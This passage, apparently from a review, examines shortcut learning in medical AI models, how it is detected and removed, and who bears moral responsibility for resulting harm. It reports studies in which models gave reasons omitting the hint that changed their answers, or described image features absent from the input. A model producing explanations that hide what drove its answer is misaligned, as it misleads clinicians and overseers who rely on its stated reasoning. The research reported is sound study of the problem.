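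In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 cases with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both models still did much better than chance, so they were using the new images to some extent. The team acknowledges that the replacements may have been harder to read. Newer models did modestly better than older ones under these stricter conditions.

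*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 on 60 Italian cases that required doctors to interpret an image. Substituting the images reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 27.9 points, depending on the model. A small drop is worrying because it means the model's answers hardly depended on the image.

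These commercial models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to their successors. *SurgCheck* (2026) indicates that the underlying problem has persisted in at least some systems. It tested five models on questions about images of operations. The questions often contained hints, such as the name of an instrument, which suggests what the surgeon is doing with it. When the researchers replaced the name with "tool" and removed similar hints, accuracy dropped substantially, although the images and correct answers were unchanged. They also ran a test without images, using LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B, a fairly small model that they had trained further for the task, so that test is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

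*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes a training remedy that pairs a case with a similar-looking image that has a different correct answer, and discourages the model from giving the same answer to both. Even if this teaches the model to use the image, it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the relevant part. The early covid-19 networks depended entirely on images and still learned to rely on irrelevant features.

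### Reasons that omit the deciding cue

Gu and colleagues also examined the models' stated reasons. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image, and in some cases the model had received no image at all. When a model misread an image at the start, its later reasoning tended to build on the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for most models, with o4-mini as the exception.

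A radiologist can catch a false description by looking at the scan, but it is harder to catch an explanation that omits something that influenced the model. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and others gave nine models the same 1,000 emergency cases with different social descriptions of the patient. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. A doctor who read one such recommendation, with a sensible medical argument for a scan, could not tell that the patient's income had influenced it without seeing the same case with the income changed.

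Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured omissions of this kind in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added hints to general multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both are older models and the questions weren't clinical, so the percentages may not apply to current medical use.

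A referral note could act as the same kind of hint. Suppose a colleague writes "probable pneumonia" on an X-ray request, and a model returns that diagnosis with a paragraph about faint cloudiness at the base of the left lung. The radiologist sees something that might be cloudiness and takes the model's output as a second reading of the image, but the model may only have repeated her colleague's guess and added a description of the lung.

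## Tests that find shortcuts, and who can run them

The radiologist can't tell from one X-ray and one score whether the score just repeats her colleague's guess. Someone who can run the model on many patients, alter its inputs or retrain it has a better chance of finding out. The most familiar test for this is external validation.

### What external validation misses

External validation exposes many weak models. Part 7 of *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models did worse on outside data. In that review, almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many developers skip the test. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, only 16.7% of studies of models for cerebrovascular disease used independent data.

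A model can pass a test at an outside hospital because that hospital's data contain the same shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warned after their work on covid-19. Public image collections make this more likely. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a collection of brain scans in which almost all the images without a tumour come from one source. A network could learn to recognise that source rather than tumours, and it would still score well on test images from the same collection. If two research groups assemble their data from the same public sources, each group's model could also pass the other's test by using the same shortcut.

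A correlation created by treatment holds wherever doctors treat patients the same way. In the invented pneumonia example, a model that predicts a 7.5% death rate for asthmatics will look accurate at every hospital that sends 90% of them to intensive care. It will fail only when doctors rely on its prediction and send asthmatics home.

A hospital with a different policy could provide an earlier warning. If it sent half of its asthmatics to intensive care, their death rate would be

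0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%,

more than twice the prediction. But investigators who looked only at the total might miss it. Among 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 other patients, they would count 1,165 deaths where the model predicted 1,065, and they could easily put the extra 9% down to sicker patients. External validation is therefore most useful at a hospital that differs in the respect that worries the investigators, and when they check the patients concerned separately.

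### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing, which doesn't need a second hospital. In their main example, they test whether a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays misuses information about the patient's age.

They first measured how much information about age the network encodes by training a new last layer to predict age. The new layer's predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years when everyone is assigned the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained solely to predict age.

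Next they measured how much the network's detection and false-alarm rates change with age, and combined the two changes into a single figure called separation. A separation of 0 means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age, and 0.02 corresponds to a difference of about 22% per decade of life.

They then varied how much age information the network encoded. They added a second output that predicted age and trained it together with the first. One setting controlled whether training encouraged the shared layers to encode age or discard it. They trained five networks at each of 25 values of this setting, which produced 125 networks that all detected fluid but encoded age to different degrees.

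Finally, Brown and colleagues checked whether networks that encoded more age information also had more uneven error rates. If so, the age information is contributing to the unevenness, which they take as the mark of a shortcut. If the unevenness doesn't change with the amount of age information, it probably has another cause.

They repeated the test after removing some patients from the training data to make the link between age and fluid stronger or weaker. They also ran it on a skin-disease model's diagnosis of acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks encoding more age information had more uneven error rates.

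| Task and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Fluid, link with age strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Fluid, link with age removed | Close to 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

Strengthening the link with age also raised the average AUC from 0.88 to 0.90. A developer who chose between the networks by AUC would have picked the ones with the stronger shortcut.

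The amount of age information in a network was a poor measure of whether the network misused it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in the networks trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on data with the strengthened link.

The acne model encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients, but the test did not identify a shortcut. Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have included too few of them. However, the acne model's correlation of 0.18 was only slightly below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

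Removing a shortcut doesn't always reduce accuracy. On the original X-ray data, networks with less age information were slightly fairer but had lower AUCs. Brown and colleagues found that networks for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut, but some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is. It requires the training data, the patients' ages or other attributes, and enough computing power to train the network many times. It can also miss a shortcut that harms all ages equally, such as reliance on a corner marker, because the error rates would not vary with age.

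### Editing one finding in an image

Researchers can test a finished model without retraining it by changing one thing in an image and leaving the rest alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the corner markers on X-rays. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from markers to diseases. The software takes a real chest X-ray and a short instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces an X-ray of the same chest with that mass added.

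A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings the team tried to add appeared in 89–99% of the images meant to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared less reliably, so the team left them out of the tests on diagnostic models.

The team then took X-rays with no recorded abnormality, added one finding to each, and ran four existing models on both versions. If a model's score for each disease depends only on that disease's own signs, adding a lung mass should not raise the score for a hernia. In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. In Ark+, the large pretrained model that did best on this test, adding a mass still raised the other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another large model, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by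 58 to 75 points when the team added other findings. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use any sign of illness as evidence for every disease, presumably because sick patients in the training data often had several.

Some of these changes may have been correct, because the software often added an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. It appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, where it makes medical sense, but also in 35–50% of those edited to show other findings. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart in such an image would be right. The editing software was trained on hospital X-rays, so it probably reproduced correlations that the test was supposed to separate. The software may also leave traces that people can't see but models respond to. The unrequested hearts are unlikely to explain every change, because adding fluid also changed the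 scores for hernia.

Cooke and colleagues also used edited images to train a new model. Its AUC was 3–19% higher than that of a similar model trained only on real X-rays in internal tests, and 1–11% higher for five of the six findings in external tests. But training against one spurious correlation introduced another, because each edited image had only one deliberate addition. The new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

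### Locating a cue and measuring its use

In December 2025, Achara and colleagues published OSCAR, a method that uses heatmaps to locate the parts of an image behind a shortcut. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained to detect the same disease on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. The software divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by importance to each network, and takes each region's median rank across the test images. If the audited network's ranking correlates with the sex network's, beyond what the balanced network explains, the audited network probably relies on sex. The team tested this on training data in which all but 50 of 10,000 X-rays showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The correlation was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network type and how they divided the images, and it fell towards zero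 as they added more exceptions. The important regions were spread widely over the chest, and reducing their influence did little good. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one type of network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. The method is only as reliable as the heatmaps, and it needs roughly aligned images and a record of each patient's sex.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, also from December 2025, compares the last layer's weights for different tasks. If w holds the weights for the disease and v those for the scanner, their alignment is w·v / (|w||v|), which is 0 when they point in unrelated directions and 1 when they point the same way. In the earlier example of an embedding with two numbers, one for cloudiness and one for the corner marker, the marker's weights are (0, 1). A disease score with weights (2, 0) has an alignment of 0 with the marker, and one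 with weights (2, 1) has an alignment of 0.45. The researchers applied the method to a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound scans of the cervix. Its weights aligned moderately with those for cervical length, an accepted warning sign, and only weakly with those for the scanner. They also aligned strongly with those for birth weight, but the researchers dismissed this result because the embedding contained little information about birth weight. A high alignment therefore means little unless the embedding encodes the attribute well. It also doesn't show which of two linked tasks depends on the other, and the method examines only one attribute at a time.

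### Methods that separate disease from shortcut

Once developers have identified a shortcut, they can try to train a model that doesn't use it. Müller and Berens compared ten ways of training a network on three datasets, each with a deliberately strong shortcut:

- handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut was the thickness of the strokes
- chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex
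- retinal scans, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial pattern that imitated scanner noise.

In each training set, 95% of the images fitted the shortcut. The toughest test reversed the association, so a network relying on the shortcut would usually be wrong.

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which repeats the rare images during training. If 5% of the images are exceptions, showing each of them 19 times as often removes the correlation. Adversarial training penalises the network when a second classifier can recover the shortcut from its embedding. The remaining methods divide the embedding into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for the shortcut, and minimise

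classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts and λ sets how much it counts. Müller and Berens tried three versions of D: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy.

| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
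| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

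The figures are AUCs on the reversed test. On chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did as well as the more elaborate methods, because the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding distance correlation improved results on the retinal scans, and it also removed more of the shortcut from the part of the embedding meant for the disease. A simple classifier could identify an X-ray patient's sex from that part 67% of the time after rebalancing alone, but only 54% of the time with distance correlation added, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

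Distance correlation and maximum mean discrepancy hardly helped on the X-rays without rebalancing. Maximum mean discrepancy lowered the AUC on ordinary test images from 0.79 to 0.74. Mutual information worked without rebalancing, but training on the digits took more than eight hours, compared with about three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

Rebalancing also works only if the data contain some exceptions to repeat. In one widely used covid-19 dataset, almost all the positive images came from a single source and the negative ones from other hospitals, so a developer would have had few or no exceptions to repeat.

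A more basic limit of all these methods, and of shortcut testing, OSCAR and the comparison of weights, is that somebody has to name the shortcut in advance and know which patients have it. Hospitals record patients' sex and usually the scanner, but they are less likely to record whether a surgeon drew on the skin before taking a photograph. Removing one known shortcut can also leave others, and Müller and Berens warn that a model may then switch to one of them. The audit in which dermatologists described whatever differed between altered photographs of moles did not need anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but it can reveal only differences that people can see.

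### Prospective evaluation

Running a model on new patients can reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for. The safest way to begin is a silent trial, in which the model produces scores but clinicians don't see them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system that ran this way at first. The team compared the system's output with how the X-rays were handled in routine care, and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

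A silent trial uses the data as they arrive, including gaps, delays and unusual patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using one to check calibration, missing data and performance in subgroups, and to count how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for. But a silent trial can't show how the model affects care. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload. It would also miss the asthma problem, because doctors who couldn't see the scores would keep sending asthmatics to intensive care and 7.5% of them would still die. Practice also varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites a 2026 study that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

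To learn what happens when doctors follow a model, investigators have to compare care with and without it. *AI as an intervention* argues for randomised trials, but because they are expensive, it recommends two cheaper steps first, a silent trial and causal off-policy evaluation. The latter uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the model. This estimate depends on much the same assumptions as an estimate of untreated risk, so it can be wrong if doctors acted on information missing from the records.

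A randomised trial avoids this problem, but only if the investigators look at the right patients. In the pneumonia example, investigators who compared only total deaths could easily miss the harm in a trial with 1,000 patients in each group. But each group would include about 100 asthmatics, of whom 7 or 8 would be expected to die without the model and 30 with it. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. By the end of the trial, the model would have caused about 22 deaths, so somebody would need to check the results for high-risk patients while the trial was still running.

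Such trials are uncommon. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had support from prospective clinical trials. Evidence can vary widely even within one specialty. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, which analyses eye images, but only retrospective studies for OphtAI and MONA DR.

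A model that passes a trial still needs monitoring, because scanners, patients and testing habits change. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends tracking changes in equipment and patients, performance in subgroups, and failures. Besides the AUC, a hospital should track which treatments patients receive and how they fare, because the AUC can rise when a prediction becomes self-fulfilling. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models.

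### Who can run each test

A hospital that buys a commercial model often receives its scores but not its weights or training data. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that finding out why a model does badly in one group of patients requires access to its internal representations, so the hospital may be able to find a failure but not explain it. Still, it can run several tests using only inputs, scores and its own records. Kamran and colleagues used the times of predictions and treatments, but not the model's weights, to recalculate the AUC of the first Epic sepsis model on predictions made before treatment began. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise found the problem with the cost label by comparing scores with records of illness.

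A clinician at the bedside usually has only one patient's score and a few minutes to assess it. She can look up who ordered a test or ask what the model was trained to predict, but neither would show how the model behaves across many patients. The table applies to commercial models whose weights the hospital cannot inspect.

| Failure | Test that would reveal it | Data or access required | Developer | Hospital | Bedside clinician |
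|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects | Randomised comparison of care with and without the model, with separate results for high-risk groups | Patients under both kinds of care, and their treatments and outcomes | Only with a partner hospital | Yes, though it may need other hospitals to reach enough patients | No |
| Care-process signals | AUC calculated only from scores before the first relevant test order or treatment | Times of scores, orders and treatments | Yes, if its data include the times | Yes | No, but can check the orders for one patient |
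| Proxy labels | Comparison of scores with a separate measure of the intended outcome, group by group | The definition of the label, and outside data on illness or need | Knows the label but may lack the outside data | Yes, if the developer discloses the label | No, but can ask what the label is |
| Image shortcuts | Edited images, or external validation where the cue and the disease are not linked | A way to run the model on chosen images | Yes | Yes, if the product accepts such images | No |
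| Image shortcuts | Shortcut testing or comparison of weights | Weights, a record of the suspected cue and, for shortcut testing, training data | Yes | No | No |

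## Moral responsibility for decisions based on a confounded model

A clinician at the bedside can run almost none of these tests. She may follow a score that rests on a shortcut, and her patient may be harmed as a result. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question from whether she is legally liable, and Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that moral responsibility and legal liability can each exist without the other.

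### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person had control over what she did, or lost it through her own recklessness. A surgeon whose hand jerks in a first, unforeseeable seizure does not meet this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the person understood what she was doing and what was likely to follow, or failed to understand through her own negligence. A doctor does not meet it if she gives a patient the standard drug and nobody could have known the patient was allergic.

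Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, compares two doctors who each fail to cure a patient because they don't know the treatment. One doesn't know it because nobody has discovered it yet, and the other because he paid no attention in medical school, which makes his ignorance culpable. Philosophers call his inattention a benighting act and his failure to cure the patient an unwitting act, and most agree that he is to blame for the second only if he is to blame for the first.

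They agree much less about when a lapse is blameworthy. On a strict view, a doctor is to blame only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. That would make blame very rare, since few students who skip a lecture believe that a patient will die as a result. Mishra favours a test closer to medical practice, in which blame depends on whether someone in the doctor's position could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Mishra also thinks a doctor is less to blame when the truth was hard to find out, particularly if it would have taken skills that doctors don't normally have.

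### The argument from a hidden shortcut

These conditions suggest a simple defence for a clinician misled by a model:

1. A clinician is to blame for a harmful decision only if she knew what made it wrong, or if her ignorance was culpable.
2. The shortcut behind the model's output made the decision wrong.
3. Because the model was opaque, she didn't know about the shortcut.
4. Her ignorance did not come from any earlier lapse of her own.

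Together, these claims imply that she is not to blame, so the defence can fail only if one of them is false.

The claim about what blame requires follows from the knowledge condition, and I know of no serious objection to it among the views above. Those views differ on how much it takes for ignorance to be culpable.

It is less clear that the shortcut alone made the decision wrong. A decision can also be wrong for a reason that the clinician can plainly see from the patient's history, without knowing anything about the model.

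Opacity hides the particular shortcut from the clinician, but she may still know that the tool is unreliable for patients like hers, and that can be enough to make her responsible. We blame a driver who sets off with worn brakes even though he can't say which bend will cause the accident. Mishra gives the example of a doctor who uses a model for childhood diseases on an older patient. If the instructions state the age limit, the doctor can hardly plead that nobody could have foreseen a mistake.

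Whether the clinician's ignorance came from her own lapse depends largely on what other people told her. If the hospital trained her to judge when the model is accurate and she ignored the training, her ignorance is culpable. If it gave her no training and she would have had to work out the statistics alone, she has a much better excuse, and the lapse may have been the hospital's.

### Four decisions

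A doctor sends home a pneumonia patient with asthma because a model puts the risk of death at 4%. In the invented example used earlier, correcting the model's asthma term raises that risk to 18%. The doctor can't see how the model treats asthma, but she knows that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. Suppose the hospital sends home patients whose risk is below 10%, and let q be the probability she ought to give to the model's having got asthma wrong. The risk she should act on is then

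4% + q × 14%,

which exceeds 10% when q is above about 43%. She could therefore have had good reason to admit the patient while still thinking that the model was probably right.

Her knowledge of asthma doesn't by itself make q that high, because a good model would already have accounted for asthma. But it does give her a reason to examine the patient again or ask how the model works. If she had time to do either and didn't, she is to blame for that. If the hospital had assured her that the model handled asthma correctly, or had left her without a bed to offer, the hospital bears much of the blame.

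The defence is stronger for a radiologist who accepts a model's finding of pneumonia when the model has responded to the scanner's image processing. She sees a faint patch that might be cloudiness and agrees. She could not have seen the cue however carefully she looked, and even a heatmap might have highlighted the lungs. She is still responsible for her own reading, so if the lungs looked clear to her and she signed the report anyway, she ignored evidence she had. Otherwise, responsibility depends on what happened before the model reached her. If the hospital replaced its scanners and never rechecked the model, it overlooked a well-known source of error. If the developer and the hospital both tested thoroughly and still missed the cue, perhaps nobody is to blame.

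A nurse sees a sepsis alert an hour after a doctor ordered blood cultures. She takes it as independent confirmation of infection and urges the team to start antibiotics, and the patient, who has no infection, reacts badly to the drug. She could have known about the order because it was in the chart. But she would also have had to know that such orders raise the alert's score, which nurses have no ordinary way of learning. If the hospital's protocol tells nurses to escalate every alert, she also had little control over whether to escalate this one.

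The hospital has a weaker excuse, especially after outside evaluations published in 2021 and 2024 found that the first Epic model performed poorly. A hospital that kept using that version after 2024 without warning its nurses was ignoring published evidence. Before 2021, hospitals had more of an excuse, although they could have done a similar check with their own records.

When a hospital allots extra care using a score trained on cost, its managers have months to decide, so they can't use an emergency as an excuse. They can ask the developer what the score predicts, and they have the illness records that would show its mismatch with need. Other health systems' use of the same kind of score was a partial excuse until 2019, when Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings on racial bias, but it is a poor one now. The nurses who run the extra-care programme are in a different position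 because they meet only the patients the score selected.

All four models could be equally opaque, so opacity can't determine who is to blame. It matters more whether the person had time to check, and whether somebody in that job should know or ask about the missing fact.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody is to blame for the radiologist's mistake, her case is an example of what Matthias (2004) describes in *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold the operator of a machine responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. The operator has control because she knows from the manual what to expect. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what these machines will do.

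One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were known beforehand, because the programmer did the best anyone could. Having a pathologist check every result would solve the problem, but the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist.

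The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office building. Most clinical models do not keep learning in this way. According to Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, only "locked" systems, whose parameters no longer change, were then eligible for approval before sale by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. A hospital can test a locked model before anyone relies on it.

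A confounded model also tends to repeat its mistakes. Nobody could have predicted that the lift in another of Matthias's examples would strand one particular executive on the 34th floor. But a model that underrates the risk of asthma may do so for every asthmatic, and somebody could discover this by switching the asthma input on and off. Matthias rightly objects that statistics about a machine's performance cannot rule out an individual error, but people can be to blame for a predictable kind of error without having foreseen which patient it would affect.

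His argument still partly holds for cues that nobody has thought of. As he points out, people can feed test cases into a neural network, but they can't look inside it to see what information is missing. Mishra calls a gap weak when a patient came to harm even though everyone followed the accepted standards of the time, and strong when the harm would have happened even under the best standards that the evidence could support. The cost-trained score arguably created a weak gap before 2019, and the remedy was a better standard. A scanner cue that every sensible test missed would create a strong gap.

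Mishra thinks it would be backwards to give up better results for patients just so that there is always somebody to blame. Medicine already accepts some harms for which nobody is to blame, such as a death from a known risk of the best available operation. The comparison holds only if the model improves results, which developers have seldom shown in trials.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

People may blame someone even when nobody clearly deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and leaves the nearest human to take the blame.

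Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, and Elish worried that the wrong person would seem responsible. Both could happen after the same accident, because the radiologist who signed the report is the easiest person to blame even if no one meets the conditions for blame.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal liability for a system's errors despite having little control over them. The complaint is also moral, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither control nor understand. In one example, a system recommends starting insulin. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may also make her doubt her own judgement.

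Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often blame themselves after an error, sometimes with serious effects on their mental health. Learning from the mistake can help them cope, but that is hard if nobody can say what went wrong inside the model.

This complaint fits the radiologist and the nurse better than the doctor who discharged the asthmatic patient, because that doctor made the final decision and knew the relevant medicine. Habli and colleagues accept that clinicians meet both conditions for the final choice, but consider this account incomplete, because clinicians can't control how the model interprets the data and often can't find out. Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental program from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis every four hours. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the program could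 recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it.

A doctor could catch that error at the bedside, but others would be harder to spot. Habli and colleagues conclude that clinicians face a dilemma. If they work out their own answer every time, the program adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they have even less control and understanding. But a doctor who knows how reliable a model is can sometimes avoid this dilemma by giving its output limited weight, as she does with a laboratory test.

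Lawton and colleagues would prefer models that show the likely result of each treatment and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. That would give the doctor more control, but it would not correct for confounding. If the model estimated the risk of going home from asthmatics who had been in intensive care, it would show a misleadingly low risk. The doctor and patient could then discuss the options properly and still make the wrong choice.

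### Dividing responsibility by what each party could find out

Many authors leave responsibility with the clinician. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, counts 13 papers that take this position, and two that point out how much influence has moved to vendors, developers and workflow designers. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* argues that software can't be a moral agent, so ultimate responsibility stays with health professionals and the institutions that use it. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the software's developers are moral agents too.

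*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that current arrangements favour software companies. Regulators can remove an incompetent clinician from practice, but no comparable sanction exists for a company. The company therefore has little incentive to make its product work better than profitability requires.

A fairer principle is to hold each party responsible for what it could have found out with reasonable effort. The developer knows the label and the training data, the hospital can compare scores with its own records, and the clinician can examine the patient. Their shares of blame don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a developer concealed that its score predicted cost and the hospital never asked, the hospital's carelessness does not make the developer's concealment less serious. Each party may assume that another has done the checking. Hospitals can reduce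 this risk by agreeing with the developer, before anyone uses the model, on who will check what.

This principle also covers tools that nobody has tested. A doctor who downloads a mole classifier with no published validation may not know that surgeons' skin markings can cause such models to make errors, but she could have checked whether anyone had tested the tool before she used it on patients. Her failure to check is the benighting act, and relying on the tool's wrong answer is the unwitting act. A doctor whose hospital built a model into the record system can more reasonably assume that somebody has tested it, so any culpable decision in that case was probably the decision to install it.

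Clinicians can also owe a patient an explanation when they are not to blame. Mishra borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between answerability, which means owing a justification for what one did, and accountability, which means being open to blame or punishment for it. Even if the radiologist deserves no blame, the patient is entitled to hear from her what she saw, that a model agreed with her, and what the hospital has since learned about its scanners.

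Holm argues that clinicians must be able to justify the evidence they bring to a shared decision, because they combine a model's output with everything else they know about the patient. He adds that they should have the means to meet this responsibility. A hospital that expects its doctors to answer for a model's advice should therefore at least tell them what the model predicts, how well it performed and for which patients.

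### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A clinician may expect blame both for following a model that is wrong and for overriding one that is right. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one participant imagined a psychiatrist who trusts a machine and whose patient then dies by suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Participants also worried about their legal position if they departed from a model's recommendation. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022) feared being sued for failing to act on a risk score or for acting too slowly. These interviews are evidence of what clinicians fear, but they don't show how often clinicians are blamed in either situation.

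Mishra describes a doctor who disagrees with a model that is about as accurate as she is. She trusts her own diagnosis without much thought, but it is wrong and the patient suffers. She seems blameworthy for trusting herself so hastily. Yet some philosophers who study disagreement defend standing firm in the same way, partly because it fits the same intuition about trusting oneself. Mishra does not resolve this puzzle.

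Judging clinicians by results leaves them in a double bind, open to blame whether they follow a model or override it. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 60 of them. If she always follows the model, 40 patients get the wrong decision, compared with 60 if she always overrides it. Under either policy, those patients could ask why she didn't do the opposite. With no other information, following the model is the better policy, so she does not deserve blame for the 40 errors that come with it.

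Confounding complicates this because the model may be much worse for one group. Suppose 10 of the 100 cases involve asthmatics, and the doctor is right in 9 of them. In the other 90, the model is right in 59 and the doctor in 31. If she follows the model for everyone except asthmatics, she makes 32 errors, compared with 40 if she always follows it. She can make that exception only if she has separate figures for asthmatics, so Mishra recommends judging a model by its accuracy in the narrowest group of patients for which figures exist.

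The hospital should collect such figures. If it has done so and given doctors a clear rule for disagreements with the model, a doctor who follows the rule has a good defence even when the result is bad. If it has given them nothing, it shares responsibility for whichever mistake they make. Lawton and colleagues expect that many clinicians who face the risk alone will turn the model off, and patients would then lose the benefit of good models too.

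### Telling patients that a model was used

Doctors might try to share the risk by telling patients that they are using a model. Many ethicists think doctors have a duty to do so. One group, quoted by Hatherley, writes that keeping silent may amount to "a form of deceit". Others argue that patients have a right to refuse the use of such a model, which they can't exercise if they don't know it is being used.

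Hatherley denies that there is such a duty, though he doesn't claim that disclosure is always unwise. He argues that hospitals should give a model with serious weaknesses a very narrow role, or not use it until they know it is reliable. Asking the patient to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the developers, hospitals and regulators who should have dealt with it. He also sees a double standard, since nobody requires doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases.

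His worry about shifting responsibility is especially convincing when a model relies on hidden shortcuts. A patient who hears that "the hospital uses AI" has not agreed to a model that misjudges asthma, because neither she nor her doctor knows about the error. If the hospital does know, it should correct the model or stop using it for asthmatics rather than rely on a sentence in a consent form.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models. Hatherley is therefore too optimistic when he suggests them as an alternative that can help clinicians notice when irrelevant information has influenced an output. His other suggestions, such as silent trials and audits before use, give the work to organisations that are better able to do it.

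His argument also has less force once a patient has been harmed. By then it is too late for the patient to consent to the risk, but disclosing the model's role may be the only way to find out who should have prevented the error. If an asthmatic patient dies at home and the family never learns that a model produced the low score, they will question the doctor's judgement and have no reason to ask the hospital how it tested the model.

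## Legal liability of clinicians, hospitals and developers

A family that learns a model was involved can sue, but even a careless developer may pay nothing if the family can't prove its case. Most claims over clinical models are likely to rest on negligence or product liability.

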